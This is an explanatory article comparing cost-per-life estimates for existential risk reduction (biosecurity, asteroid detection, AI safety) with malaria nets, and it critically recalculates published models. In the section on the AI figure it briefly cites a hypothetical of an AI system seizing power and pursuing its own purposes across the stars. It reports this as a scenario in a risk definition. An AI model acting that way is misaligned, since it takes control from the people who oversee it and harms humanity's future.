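# Cost-effectiveness of existential risk reduction in expected lives per dollar

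## How is the cost of an expected life calculated, and what did the first biosecurity estimate find?

Cost-effectiveness estimates of existential risk reduction measure how many lives a dollar saves, on average, when spent on making human extinction less likely. An early example is Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), which deals with asteroids. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) applies the same method to disease and biological weapons, and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill added AI in 2021. Many of the results look far better than anything in global health. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that this is because of mistakes in the calculations, which often inflate the answer by a factor of ten, a hundred or more.

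In May 2026 the charity evaluator GiveWell approved its largest grant to date, for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) puts the grant at $276 million and the deaths averted at about 67,000, or roughly $4,100 per life. GiveWell can partly check this kind of forecast, because data from 2023–24 suggest that earlier net campaigns in the country lowered child mortality by about as much as it had predicted. No household survey can measure how many lives the same money would save if it went towards preventing extinction, so that number has to be calculated.

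### Expected lives and life-years

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The review *Extinction of the human species* points out that it includes a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Most of the cost-effectiveness models count only extinction.

Expected lives saved are the change in the probability of an outcome multiplied by the number of lives that depend on it. Suppose a flood has a 20% chance of killing all 1,000 people in a town, and a $40,000 wall would lower that chance to 19%. The wall would save 10 expected lives (one percentage point of 1,000) at $4,000 each, even though it will most likely make no difference because there will most likely be no flood.

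That one-point drop is an absolute risk reduction. A relative risk reduction is a share of the starting risk, so a wall with a 1% relative reduction would lower the chance from 20% to 19.8% and save 2 expected lives, at $20,000 each. People describe both walls as "reducing the risk by 1%", but their effects differ by a factor of five. With a starting risk of 2%, the factor would be fifty. The risks below are all 2% or less, and most are much less.

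Many estimates are in life-years instead of lives. A life-year is one year lived by one person, and a life counts as 50 to 100 life-years, depending on the source. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use 50. At that rate, the malaria nets cost about $80 per life-year.

### The asteroid precedent

Matheny estimated that a system to detect and deflect dangerous asteroids over the next century would cost $20 billion, or about $2.50 per life-year saved. (Millett and Snyder-Beattie quote this result but give the cost as $1 billion, which appears to be a slip.) At $20 billion, the system would save 8 billion expected life-years. Matheny assumed a future population of 10 billion lasting 1.6 million years, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ life-years, so his estimate implies that the system would lower the chance of extinction by one in two million.

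Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, repeated the calculation for the asteroid surveys that astronomers have carried out since the 1990s, which cost about $600 million. He estimated a cost of about $18,000 per life, assuming that humanity stays on Earth and has about 10¹⁴ lives ahead of it. At 100 years per life, that is $180 per life-year, some seventy times Matheny's $2.50. Newberry assumed that a very large impact would have only a 1% chance of causing extinction and that early warning would have only a 5% chance of averting the damage, though he describes the 5% as a placeholder. With the same surveys and the same asteroid risk, a single dollar would save around 500 million lives if people spread through the solar system and 10²⁷ lives were at stake.

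### Millett and Snyder-Beattie's formula

For biological risks, Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculate the cost per life-year as

C / (N × L × R)

where C is the money spent, N is the number of events of a given kind expected in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each event, and R is the relative reduction in risk that the money buys. For extinction, N is a small fraction and amounts to the probability of extinction within the century.

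The cost is based on a 2012 World Bank estimate that bringing the world's human and animal health systems up to minimal international standards would take $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended this to a century, allowing for cheaper maintenance and occasional upgrades, and settled on $250 billion, or $2.5 billion a year.

For L they followed Matheny in assuming 10 billion people for 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, and rounded the result down to 10¹⁶ life-years. With that many life-years at stake, even a very small reduction in extinction risk can be cost-effective. To match malaria nets at $80 per life-year, $1 billion spent on vaccines, AI safety or anything else would have to save 12.5 million expected life-years, which means lowering the chance of extinction by about one in 800 million.

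R has two values. The World Bank thought that better health systems would prevent at least 20% of pandemics, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied the same 20% to bioterrorism and biological warfare. For extinction they assumed 1%. They reasoned that a disease able to kill everyone would probably be designed to get past medical defences, so good hospitals and laboratories would help much less. This reasoning is sensible, but the 1% is still an assumption, and the final answer is directly proportional to it.

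### Three guesses at the risk

There is no record of human extinctions from which to read off N, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated it in three separate ways.

Model 1 uses an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median participant gave a 0.05% chance that a natural pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 2% chance that an engineered one would. With the 2% figure, N × L is 0.02 × 10¹⁶, or 2 × 10¹⁴ expected life-years lost. One per cent of that is 2 × 10¹² life-years, and dividing $250 billion by this number gives a cost of 12.5 cents per life-year. The same calculation with the 0.05% figure gives $5 per life-year.

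The figures in "$0.125 to $5" are separate estimates for engineered and natural pandemics, not the ends of an uncertainty range. Better health systems would presumably reduce both risks, which add up to 2.05%, so the survey would imply a cost of about 12 cents. The main uncertainty is whether the survey is informative at all, since Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the answers "likely highly subjective and unreliable".

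Model 2 starts from Gryphon Scientific's detailed 2015 assessment of the risks of research on dangerous pathogens. The consultancy estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in such research in the United States would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to allow for research in other countries. They then assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a pandemic would lead to extinction or permanent collapse, a number they call "somewhat arbitrary" and think is far too low. Over a century, this puts N between 1.6 and 80 in a million and the cost between $31 and $1,600 per life-year.

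Model 3 extrapolates from the death tolls of past terrorism and war. These roughly follow a power law, meaning that every tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor, about 3 for terrorism with chemical or biological weapons and about 2.6 for war. If the pattern continues up to 5 billion deaths, about 1 attack in 70,000 and 1 war in 10,000 would be that deadly. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and one new war every two years. They also assumed that biological weapons would be responsible in a tenth of those extreme wars, and that a tenth of the biological catastrophes from either source would end in extinction. This gives two separate risks for the century, about 1 in 7,000 from terrorism and 1 in 20,000 from war, with costs of $18 and $50 per life-year respectively. These estimates are uncertain because the extrapolation runs far beyond the deadliest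 war in history, where there are no data to test whether the pattern holds.

### What the results were compared with

In 2017, Millett and Snyder-Beattie compared their figures with other biosecurity spending by applying the same $250 billion cost to smaller events. For a biological disaster that kills 10,000 to 100,000 people once a century, the cost is $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year. For the smallest incidents, with one to ten deaths each, it is $25 million to $250 million. By this estimate, preventing extinction is at least 100 times cheaper per life-year than preventing any of these. They did not compare their figures with malaria nets, but Greaves and MacAskill later made a similar comparison.

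This is a rather weak comparison, because nobody would rebuild the world's health systems to stop incidents that kill ten people. The main reason to do so is to prevent ordinary pandemics, which the table omits. *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, a chapter by Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues in the World Bank's 2025 survey of disease priorities, reports modelling that puts the expected toll of future respiratory pandemics at about 2.5 million deaths a year. If $2.5 billion a year prevented a fifth of those deaths, it would save 500,000 lives a year at $5,000 each. That is close to the cost of saving a life with malaria nets, even without counting future generations, so preventing ordinary pandemics may be the best conventional argument for the spending.

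### Leaving out most of the future

Nearly all of the 10¹⁶ life-years belong to people who do not exist yet, while governments answer mainly to people alive today. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore repeated the calculation with a discount rate, which makes costs and benefits count for less the further in the future they occur.

At a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless stream of 10 billion life-years a year is worth 10¹² life-years today, one ten-thousandth of the undiscounted 10¹⁶. At 5% it is worth 2 × 10¹¹. Discounting also reduces the costs, because the $250 billion is spread over a century and is worth about $50 billion today at 5%, so raising the rate from 1% to 5% less than doubles the cost per life-year.

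| Source of the risk figure | Expected extinctions per century | Cost per life-year, no discounting | Discounted at 1% | Discounted at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: conference survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $770 to $30,000 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Model 2: laboratory accidents | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $190,000 to $9.7 million | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Model 3: power law | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $110,000 to $310,000 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

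Rich countries commonly regard anything under $100,000 as a reasonable price for a quality-adjusted life-year, which is a year of life weighted by the person's health. The survey model's estimates are below that threshold at both discount rates. The laboratory model's estimates are far above it, and the power-law model's are also above it, though its lower estimate at the 1% discount rate comes close. So for someone who cares mostly about the near future, the case for biosecurity spending depends on believing the conference survey.

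Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that even the discounted figures favour work on extinction over work on smaller biological threats. This is clearly right when the comparison is with the smallest incidents. It is less clear for the laboratory model, because its upper figures of $9.7 million and $16 million are well above the $250,000 to $2.5 million for a once-a-century disaster.

### Which inputs are data, and what has changed since

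The historical data on wars and attacks are patchy. The World Bank's cost is a professional estimate for a five-year programme, and Gryphon Scientific's accident rates come from a detailed risk model. Almost everything that connects these figures to extinction is a guess: the 1% reduction, the 1 in 10,000 figure, the two separate 10% figures in the power-law model, and the survey answers.

The cost now looks too low. The World Bank's *Prevent Rather Than Fight the Next Pandemic with a One Health Approach* (2022) announced a report on stopping pandemics at their source in animals, and Down To Earth's *Prevention better than cure* puts the cost in that report at $10.3 billion to $11.5 billion a year. The measures differ from the 2012 package, so the comparison is rough. If the cost of the 1% reduction rose in proportion, every undiscounted figure in the table would rise a little more than fourfold.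 The power-law model would then give roughly $80 to $220 per life-year, no better than malaria nets, and the $5,000 per life for ordinary pandemics would become more than $20,000. Sharma and colleagues cite a higher cost, $20 billion to $30 billion a year for preventing the spread of animal diseases to humans, and caution that nobody knows how well the measures would work.

Researchers still disagree about the size of the risk. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Snyder-Beattie put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3% within our lifetimes, close to the 2008 survey's estimate. In *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad considers similar estimates of 1.0% to 3.3% by 2100 and finds them "a bit too high", citing the scepticism of many biosecurity and public health experts. In 2022, a much more careful survey than the 2008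 one had 169 forecasters and subject experts spend several months on questions about extinction. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both groups thought biological risk less likely to cause extinction than either AI or nuclear weapons.

Newer evidence on smaller epidemics could also be used in the laboratory model. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which OpenAI's o3 model could do by April 2025. The laboratory model had used 0.016% to 0.8% for a global pandemic. Using 1.5% instead, and keeping the model's 1 in 10,000 figure, would lower its cost to about $17 per life-year.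 This is generous, since an epidemic that kills 100,000 people need not be global, and the survey did not ask about extinction.

The same experts estimated that the yearly risk would be 1.25% in a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, and 0.4% if AI companies and DNA suppliers adopted certain safeguards. That is a relative reduction (R) of about two-thirds. Snyder-Beattie's team thinks that its current plan, which relies heavily on protective equipment and other simple technology, could cut the risk of the worst catastrophes by at least half. If $250 billion bought a 50% reduction instead of 1%, every cost in the table would fall fiftyfold, but it is hard to say whether it would. *The four pillars*, a 2025 outline of the plan, lists reusable respirators at $20 to $80 each, so one for every person on Earth would cost between $160 billion and $650 billion,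 and they would need replacing after about 20 years.

None of this later work changes L. The figure of 10¹⁶ life-years assumes that if humanity avoids extinction by disease, it will survive for the full 1.6 million years. This makes no allowance for nuclear war, AI or anything else ending humanity sooner, and Thorstad's recalculation starts from that omission.

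## Does spending on AI safety or pandemics save more lives per dollar than malaria nets?

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill compared work on asteroids, pandemics and AI directly with malaria nets. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. If it is true, a society deciding how to spend its money should first consider effects more than about a century away, because earlier benefits will rarely change the decision.

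To argue for this, they needed to show that at least one way of spending money has far-future benefits much larger than any near-term benefits on offer. They compared malaria nets, which save one life per $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, with the expected lives that $100 saves by lowering the risk of extinction. The comparison counts a life that exists because humanity survived the same as a life saved, and it leaves out any long-run effects of the nets.

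Recent estimates are still close to the $4,000 figure. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists average costs per life saved, for grants made in 2022–24, of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for vaccine incentives and $5,500 for nets. These are also estimates, but their uncertainty is modest for this subject. For the 2026 grant in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, GiveWell's 25th and 75th percentile estimates differ by a factor of about four.

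### How many future lives?

Greaves and MacAskill used three figures for the number of future lives. The smallest, 10¹⁴, assumes 10 billion lives a century for a million years, which is roughly how long a mammal species lasts. At 100 years per life, that is about the same as the 10¹⁶ life-years in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity paper.

The middle figure is 10¹⁸. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of Newberry's 10²⁷ lives across the solar system adds that many to the expected number.

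They think any reasonable estimate would be at least 10²⁴, their main figure, because the largest possible futures dominate the average. They did not derive this figure from a particular calculation. A 50% chance of no future people only halves the expected number, but adding a 1% chance of 10¹⁸ lives to an estimate of 10¹⁴ makes it about a hundred times larger. By the same reasoning, a 0.1% chance of settling the solar system is enough to reach 10²⁴.

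The 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* used only 10¹⁵ expected future lives, based on a 1% chance that civilization lasts another billion years on Earth. The draft mentioned space settlement but left it out of the estimate. Including it later made the main estimate a billion times larger. The paper is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad.

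### The four estimates

The table shows how many lives each option saves per $100. Nets save 0.025. The last column, which is not in the paper, divides 0.025 by the reduction in risk to give the number of future lives at which each option would save as many lives per dollar as nets.

| Option | Reduction in risk per $100 | Lives saved if 10²⁴ to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ | Future lives needed to match nets |
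|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard asteroid survey | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Further asteroid detection | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 10¹⁷ |
| Pandemic prevention | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| AI safety | 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 25 billion |

If there will be 10²⁴ future lives, even the least cost-effective option saves 12 million times as many expected lives per dollar as malaria nets. Only AI safety and the Spaceguard survey still save more than nets if the number is 10¹⁴.

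Spaceguard was NASA's programme to find large asteroids near the Earth, and its estimated cost per life saved depends on which costs are included. Greaves and MacAskill used the $71 million spent by 2012, which gives $2,000 per life if there are 10¹⁴ future lives. Newberry's figure of about $18,000, well above that for nets, is higher mainly because he counted about $600 million in costs. That money is already spent, and astronomers have found nearly all the largest asteroids, so the chance that one of the rest will hit the Earth in the next century is only about 1 in 150 million. Finding them would cost up to $1.2 billion. For that spending to match nets, 10 billion people would have to live in each century for a billion years, which is about as long as the Earth will stay habitable.

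For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill started from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's risk models but left out the conference survey, which they considered flawed. They took the geometric mean of the other two models, to keep the higher estimate from dominating, and got a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction this century. They kept the assumption that spending $250 billion would reduce this risk by 1% in relative terms. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the cost is about $5,500 per life saved, slightly worse than nets. Using the World Bank's newer cost estimates would raise that figure about fourfold, while using the survey's 2% risk with the original $250 billion would lower it to $12.50.

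### Where the AI figure comes from

In surveys, experts tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1% to 10%. Greaves and MacAskill used a lower figure of 0.1% over the coming century to be conservative. They estimated that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen.

One per cent of 0.1% is 0.001%, or 10⁻⁵. Since $1 billion is ten million lots of $100, each $100 lowers the risk by 10⁻¹². With 10¹⁴ future lives, that saves 100 lives per $100, or one life per dollar.

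Surveys support the 0.1% figure, but the 1% is a judgement. Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide estimates of this kind. In the 2019 draft, they simply asked the reader to suppose that $1 billion would reduce the risk by 0.001%. The 2021 paper gets the same 0.001% by multiplying 0.1% by 1%, so they may have chosen the two inputs to fit a result they already found plausible.

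The 1% estimate could be much too high without changing the conclusion. With 10¹⁴ future lives, AI safety spending saves 4,000 times as many expected lives per dollar as nets, so nets would save more only if $1 billion averted less than 0.00025% of AI catastrophes. With 10²⁴ lives, the estimate would have to be 40 trillion times too high. This is why Greaves and MacAskill are not very worried about the exact numbers. But the argument holds only if the spending reduces the risk on balance. If it slightly raises the risk, a larger future means more expected lives lost.

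Besides extinction, their definition of an AI catastrophe includes an AI system that takes power and then settles the stars for its own purposes, and a dictator who uses AI to make a regime permanent. These futures could contain a huge number of people or conscious AI systems, with much worse lives than they could have had. Preventing such an outcome doesn't add lives, so the table's figures for AI represent an effect *as valuable as* saving that many lives.

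They included these cases because they thought the argument for preventing extinction was fragile. In the 2019 draft they warned that it depends on a disputed view about people who do not exist yet. Many person-affecting views, which hold that an outcome can only be bad if it is bad for somebody, imply that people who are never born lose nothing, so extinction would be terrible mainly for those who die in it. Making future lives better is easier to defend, since nearly everyone agrees that it matters whether the people who will exist have good lives.

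### Counting only people alive now

For someone who cares only about the 8 billion people alive today, nets save about three times as many lives per dollar if the risk of everyone dying is 0.1%. If $1 billion lowers that risk by 0.001 percentage points, it saves 80,000 expected lives, at $12,500 each. The same money spent on nets, at $4,000 per life, would save 250,000.

At a 5% risk, the same $1 billion would save 4 million lives at $250 each, sixteen times as many per dollar as nets. AI safety and nets would save the same number of lives per dollar at a risk of about 0.3%. Counting life-years raises this break-even risk to about 0.5%, because nets mostly save young children, while extinction would kill people who have on average lived about half their lives. The break-even risk would be higher still if many AI catastrophes left people alive, or happened after most people alive today had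 died of other causes.

Most published estimates of AI risk are above that level. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5%. In a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 researchers, the median was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. If these researchers are roughly right and $1 billion does avert 1% of the risk, spending on AI safety saves more lives per dollar than nets, even without counting future generations.

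Some donors have to choose at this scale. Coefficient Giving (2026), the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, which it described as a one-off surge.

Pandemic prevention does much worse on this test. Spending $250 billion to cut a 1 in 22,000 risk by 1% saves about 3,600 people alive today, at $69 million per life, not counting ordinary pandemics.

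A few years earlier, Gregory Lewis made a similar estimate in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good with their time and money. He assumed that the risk of extinction from all causes this century was 1%, spread evenly over the years, and that spending $1 billion every year would reduce that risk by 1% in relative terms.

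If everyone had died in 2018, 7.6 billion people would have lost about 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years. One year's share of the risk is 0.01%. If $1 billion cuts that by 1%, the risk falls by one in a million, which saves about 250,000 life-years at $4,000 each. Lewis used ranges for the inputs and got an average of $9,200 per life-year, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. He concluded that this was good value by the standards of health spending in rich countries, but worse than the best global health charities. Nets cost about $80 per life-year, so they save more than a hundred times as many life-years per dollar as his average estimate.

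Lewis starts with a risk ten times higher than Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1%, but his cost per life is also about ten times higher because he assumes that reducing the risk costs more.

| Estimate | Risk this century | Cost of cutting the risk by 1% of its value | Cost per present life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI | 0.1% | $1 billion | $12,500 |
| The same, with the surveys' 5% risk | 5% | $1 billion | $250 |
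| Lewis, all causes | 1% | $100 billion | about $130,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, pandemics | 0.0045% | $250 billion | $69 million |

Lewis's figure in the last column comes from simple multiplication and would be higher if it used his ranges. All four rows assume a 1% relative reduction, but its cost varies by a factor of 250. At Lewis's price, saving a life would cost $25,000 even if the risk from AI were 5%, so nets would save more lives per dollar.

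One reason to expect AI safety to be cheaper is that the $250 billion health programme is not aimed specifically at extinction, whereas Greaves and MacAskill had carefully targeted AI work in mind. Another is that AI safety was badly neglected when they wrote. In 2020, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with a focus on it and spent less than $30 million a year. The first few million dollars in a new field can go to the best people and projects, but it is much less clear that a whole billion could be spent equally well, or that the next billion would do as much as the first.

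### What would be worth paying?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones also leaves out future generations in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), but he uses a much easier test than beating malaria nets. US government agencies value an American life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. That is 2,500 times the cost of saving a life with nets. At that rate, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

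Jones's baseline is a 1% risk of extinction from AI over the next decade. He assumes that money could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Optimal spending in his model is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. He also ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but was zero in a third of the runs. It is also zero under the baseline assumptions if the risk is 0.1%, the figure that Greaves and MacAskill use. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's more modest conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year.

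The 15.8% figure, from the March 2025 version of the paper, is hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million per life. Spending at that rate for ten years would total about $134,000 per person and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 per person. Jones appears to have counted the effects of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If so, correcting this would reduce the baseline recommendation to zero, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

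This is not a strong argument against spending on AI safety, because Jones's baseline is very pessimistic about how much spending reduces the risk. It implies that the first $1 billion would remove about 0.001% of the risk, roughly a thousandth of the 1% that Greaves and MacAskill assume. Under their assumption, even at a 0.1% risk, the cost per life is $12,500, which is 1/800 of the $10 million threshold. Whether AI safety passes Jones's test therefore depends mostly on how effective the spending is, which also decides the comparison with nets.

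### What does AI safety money achieve?

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) collects several estimates of the cost of reducing existential risk. The post is mostly older work, and it expresses each estimate as the cost of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI is $10 billion. Counting only people alive today, that reduction would save 800,000 lives in expectation (0.01% of 8 billion), so it would have to cost less than about $3.2 billion, or $4,000 per life, to beat malaria nets.

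Open Philanthropy once used $20 billion as the most it would be worth paying for risk reduction before global health became the better choice. NunoSempere points out that people often confuse such a ceiling with an estimate of the actual cost. The actual cost could be much lower, just as someone who values good headphones at $6,000 might buy an excellent pair for under $500.

NunoSempere tried to estimate the actual cost of reducing existential risk by looking at the AI safety community as a whole. The estimate assumed that 300 to 10,000 people had each worked for three to seven years, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and had together reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%. This gives a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per 0.01 percentage points of risk reduced, or about $2 to $1,600 per expected life saved, counting only people alive today. The whole range is below the cost of saving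 a life with malaria nets.

The numbers of people and salaries can be checked, at least roughly. But the 0.01% to 2% is a guess at the quantity that needs to be measured, so the calculation isn't evidence that the money works. A commenter on Lewis's post described how a similar guess was made. The commenter had helped build a model in which 10,000 researchers working for ten years would lower existential risk by one percentage point. The commenter wrote that the number was "just pulled from the air as 'reasonable sounding'", and now thought the resulting cost should be ten to a hundred times higher.

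NunoSempere also considers that AI safety work may have done harm. People worried about AI risk helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and by warning that AI would be powerful, they may have encouraged others to build it. NunoSempere thinks technical safety research is relatively harmless and leaves these possible harms out of the estimate.

A randomised trial of preventing extinction is impossible, but some of the intermediate steps can be studied. For example, one could compare applicants who were narrowly accepted onto an AI safety training programme with those who were narrowly rejected, to see whether the first group went on to do more useful research. This would show whether the programme produces researchers, but not how much their research lowers the risk of extinction.

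Greaves and MacAskill also reply that if nobody knows which projects work, a society could fund research to find out, or invest the money until a good opportunity appears. They argue that this lack of evidence would defeat longtermism only if nothing we could do, now or later, had a real chance of improving the far future. That seems right, but a donor choosing this year between AI safety and nets would still need to know whether $1 billion averts anywhere near 1% of the risk.

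## How much do the estimates shrink when other risks and falling birth rates are counted?

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that humanity is very unlikely to live out the long future that estimates like Greaves and MacAskill's assume. Other catastrophes could end humanity later, and people may have too few children to reach the population that longtermists imagine. *Ethics* published a later version in 2024 as *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*.

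Thorstad accepts the ethical claims that future lives count as much as present ones and that people should maximise expected value. He identifies three mistakes in estimates of how many lives there will be: confusing cumulative risk with per-century risk, ignoring background risk, and ignoring changes in birth rates.

### Lasting a billion years

Nick Bostrom has a well-known example in which 1 billion people live on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of 100 years each. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 100 million expected lives.

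The multiplication is right, but it uses cumulative risk, the probability that at least one catastrophe happens in the whole billion years. People alive today can mostly affect the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few. If the risk is r in each century, humanity survives all ten million centuries with probability (1 − r)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. For that probability to be even 10⁻⁸, r can be at most about 1.8 in a million. (The working paper gives 1.6, a small error.) Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, about 100,000 times higher. At 20% per century, the chance of surviving just 100 centuries is about 2 in 10 billion.

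In a forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord replied that the spending Bostrom has in mind only needs to keep humanity alive in case the risk falls for other reasons. It doesn't need to cause this enormous fall itself. Ord thinks a one-in-a-million chance of such a fall would be enough, and his own estimate of that chance is much higher. The nautilus family has survived for 500 million years, so very low extinction risks do occur in nature.

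This is a good answer to the charge that Bostrom is asking for the impossible, but it doesn't support his estimate. If the chance of a billion-year future is one in a million, cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ saves about 100 expected lives in that future instead of 100 million.

### The biosecurity estimate, recalculated

Thorstad's main example is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate for biosecurity. Their 10¹⁶ life-years are 10,000 centuries with 10¹² life-years in each. Thorstad multiplies each century by the chance that humanity survives to the end of it, which gives an expected future of

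10¹² × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … + (1 − r)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰] life-years

where r is the total risk per century. At 20%, the sum in square brackets is only 4.

If b is the part of r that comes from biology, a 1% relative cut in biological risk this century adds 10¹² × 0.01b / r life-years. The same cut in every century adds very nearly 10¹² × 0.01b / r². In the original estimate, the gain is 10¹² × 0.01b × 10,000 life-years. The cost per life-year therefore rises by a factor of 10,000 × r if the cut lasts one century and 10,000 × r² if it lasts forever.

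At a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the estimates shrink by a factor of 2,000 for a cut in this century's risk and 400 for a permanent cut. Preventing extinction this century gains five centuries on average, including this one, because 1 divided by 0.2 is 5. That is 1/2,000 of 10,000 centuries. A permanent cut applies for five centuries on average, with five centuries at stake in each, so it gains 25 centuries, or 1/400 of 10,000. At a total risk of 1% per century, the factors are 100 and 1.

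| Source of the risk figure | Original cost per life-year | 20% total risk, cut in every century | 20%, cut in one century | 1% total risk, cut in every century | 1%, cut in one century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $2,000 | $250 to $10,000 | $0.25 to $5 | $25 to $500 |
| Laboratory accidents | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million | $31 to $1,600 | $3,100 to $156,000 |
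| Power law | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

The survey row differs from Thorstad's working paper, which gives the survey's lower risk as 0.005. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give 0.0005, the only value that produces their $5 figure. Thorstad's highest costs in that row are therefore ten times too low, which makes biosecurity look better than it should. In the last column, the table has $25 where he has $13, because biological risk can't be 2% if the total risk is 1%.

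Thorstad reads the original estimate as a 1% cut in biological risk in all centuries. This seems wrong, since Millett and Snyder-Beattie price "1 century's worth of global protection" and count the events expected in one century. If so, the one-century columns give the right correction. The every-century columns also assume that a single payment of $250 billion protects everyone forever. If the payment had to be repeated each century, the expected cost at 20% risk would be five times higher, which would raise the factor from 400 back to 2,000.

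Thorstad compares these costs with a benchmark of $100 per life-year for the best global health charities, close to the $80 for malaria nets. If the cut in risk lasts only one century, every estimate exceeds the benchmark when total risk is 20%, and only part of the survey's range meets it when total risk is 1%.

In the one-century result, the cost per life-year is $25 divided by biology's share of total existential risk. The cost meets Thorstad's benchmark only if that share is at least a quarter. The median estimates in the 2008 survey were about 2% for pandemics and 19% for extinction from all causes, which implies a share of about 11% and a cost of about $230 per life-year.

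Ord accepts that if risk stays high, the value of preventing extinction falls from "overwhelming" to just "large". But he doesn't think it is a mistake to assume humanity will last as long as a typical species, and he considers permanently high risk a more contentious assumption. He also objects to the word "mistakes", since Thorstad disputes other people's assumptions about the world, not their moral mathematics.

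That is reasonable for Millett and Snyder-Beattie's laboratory and power-law models, in which biological risk is tiny. It is less reasonable for the survey model. A 2% risk of extinction from pandemics, repeated every century, would by itself leave humanity about 50 centuries on average, which is hard to reconcile with assuming 10,000 centuries in the same model. Thorstad notes in a footnote that the number of catastrophes and the size of the future depend on each other, but that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated them separately. Ord wished Thorstad had developed this point further.

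### Why a higher risk doesn't help

In *High risk, low reward*, also from 2023, Thorstad extends the argument from biological risk to existential risk as a whole. He uses the Simple Model to test the common assumption that the more dangerous this century is, the more valuable it is to make it safer. The model is a version of one that he credits, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

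In the Simple Model, every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r, and extinction ends everything. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

This is four centuries' worth at a 20% risk and 999 centuries' worth at 0.1%.

Suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and that later risks stay the same. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which adds up to v/r. Multiplying the two gives

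f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of a given relative cut in extinction risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, the cut prevents extinction more often, but humanity's expected future is also shorter. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, and removing all of this century's risk is worth one century.

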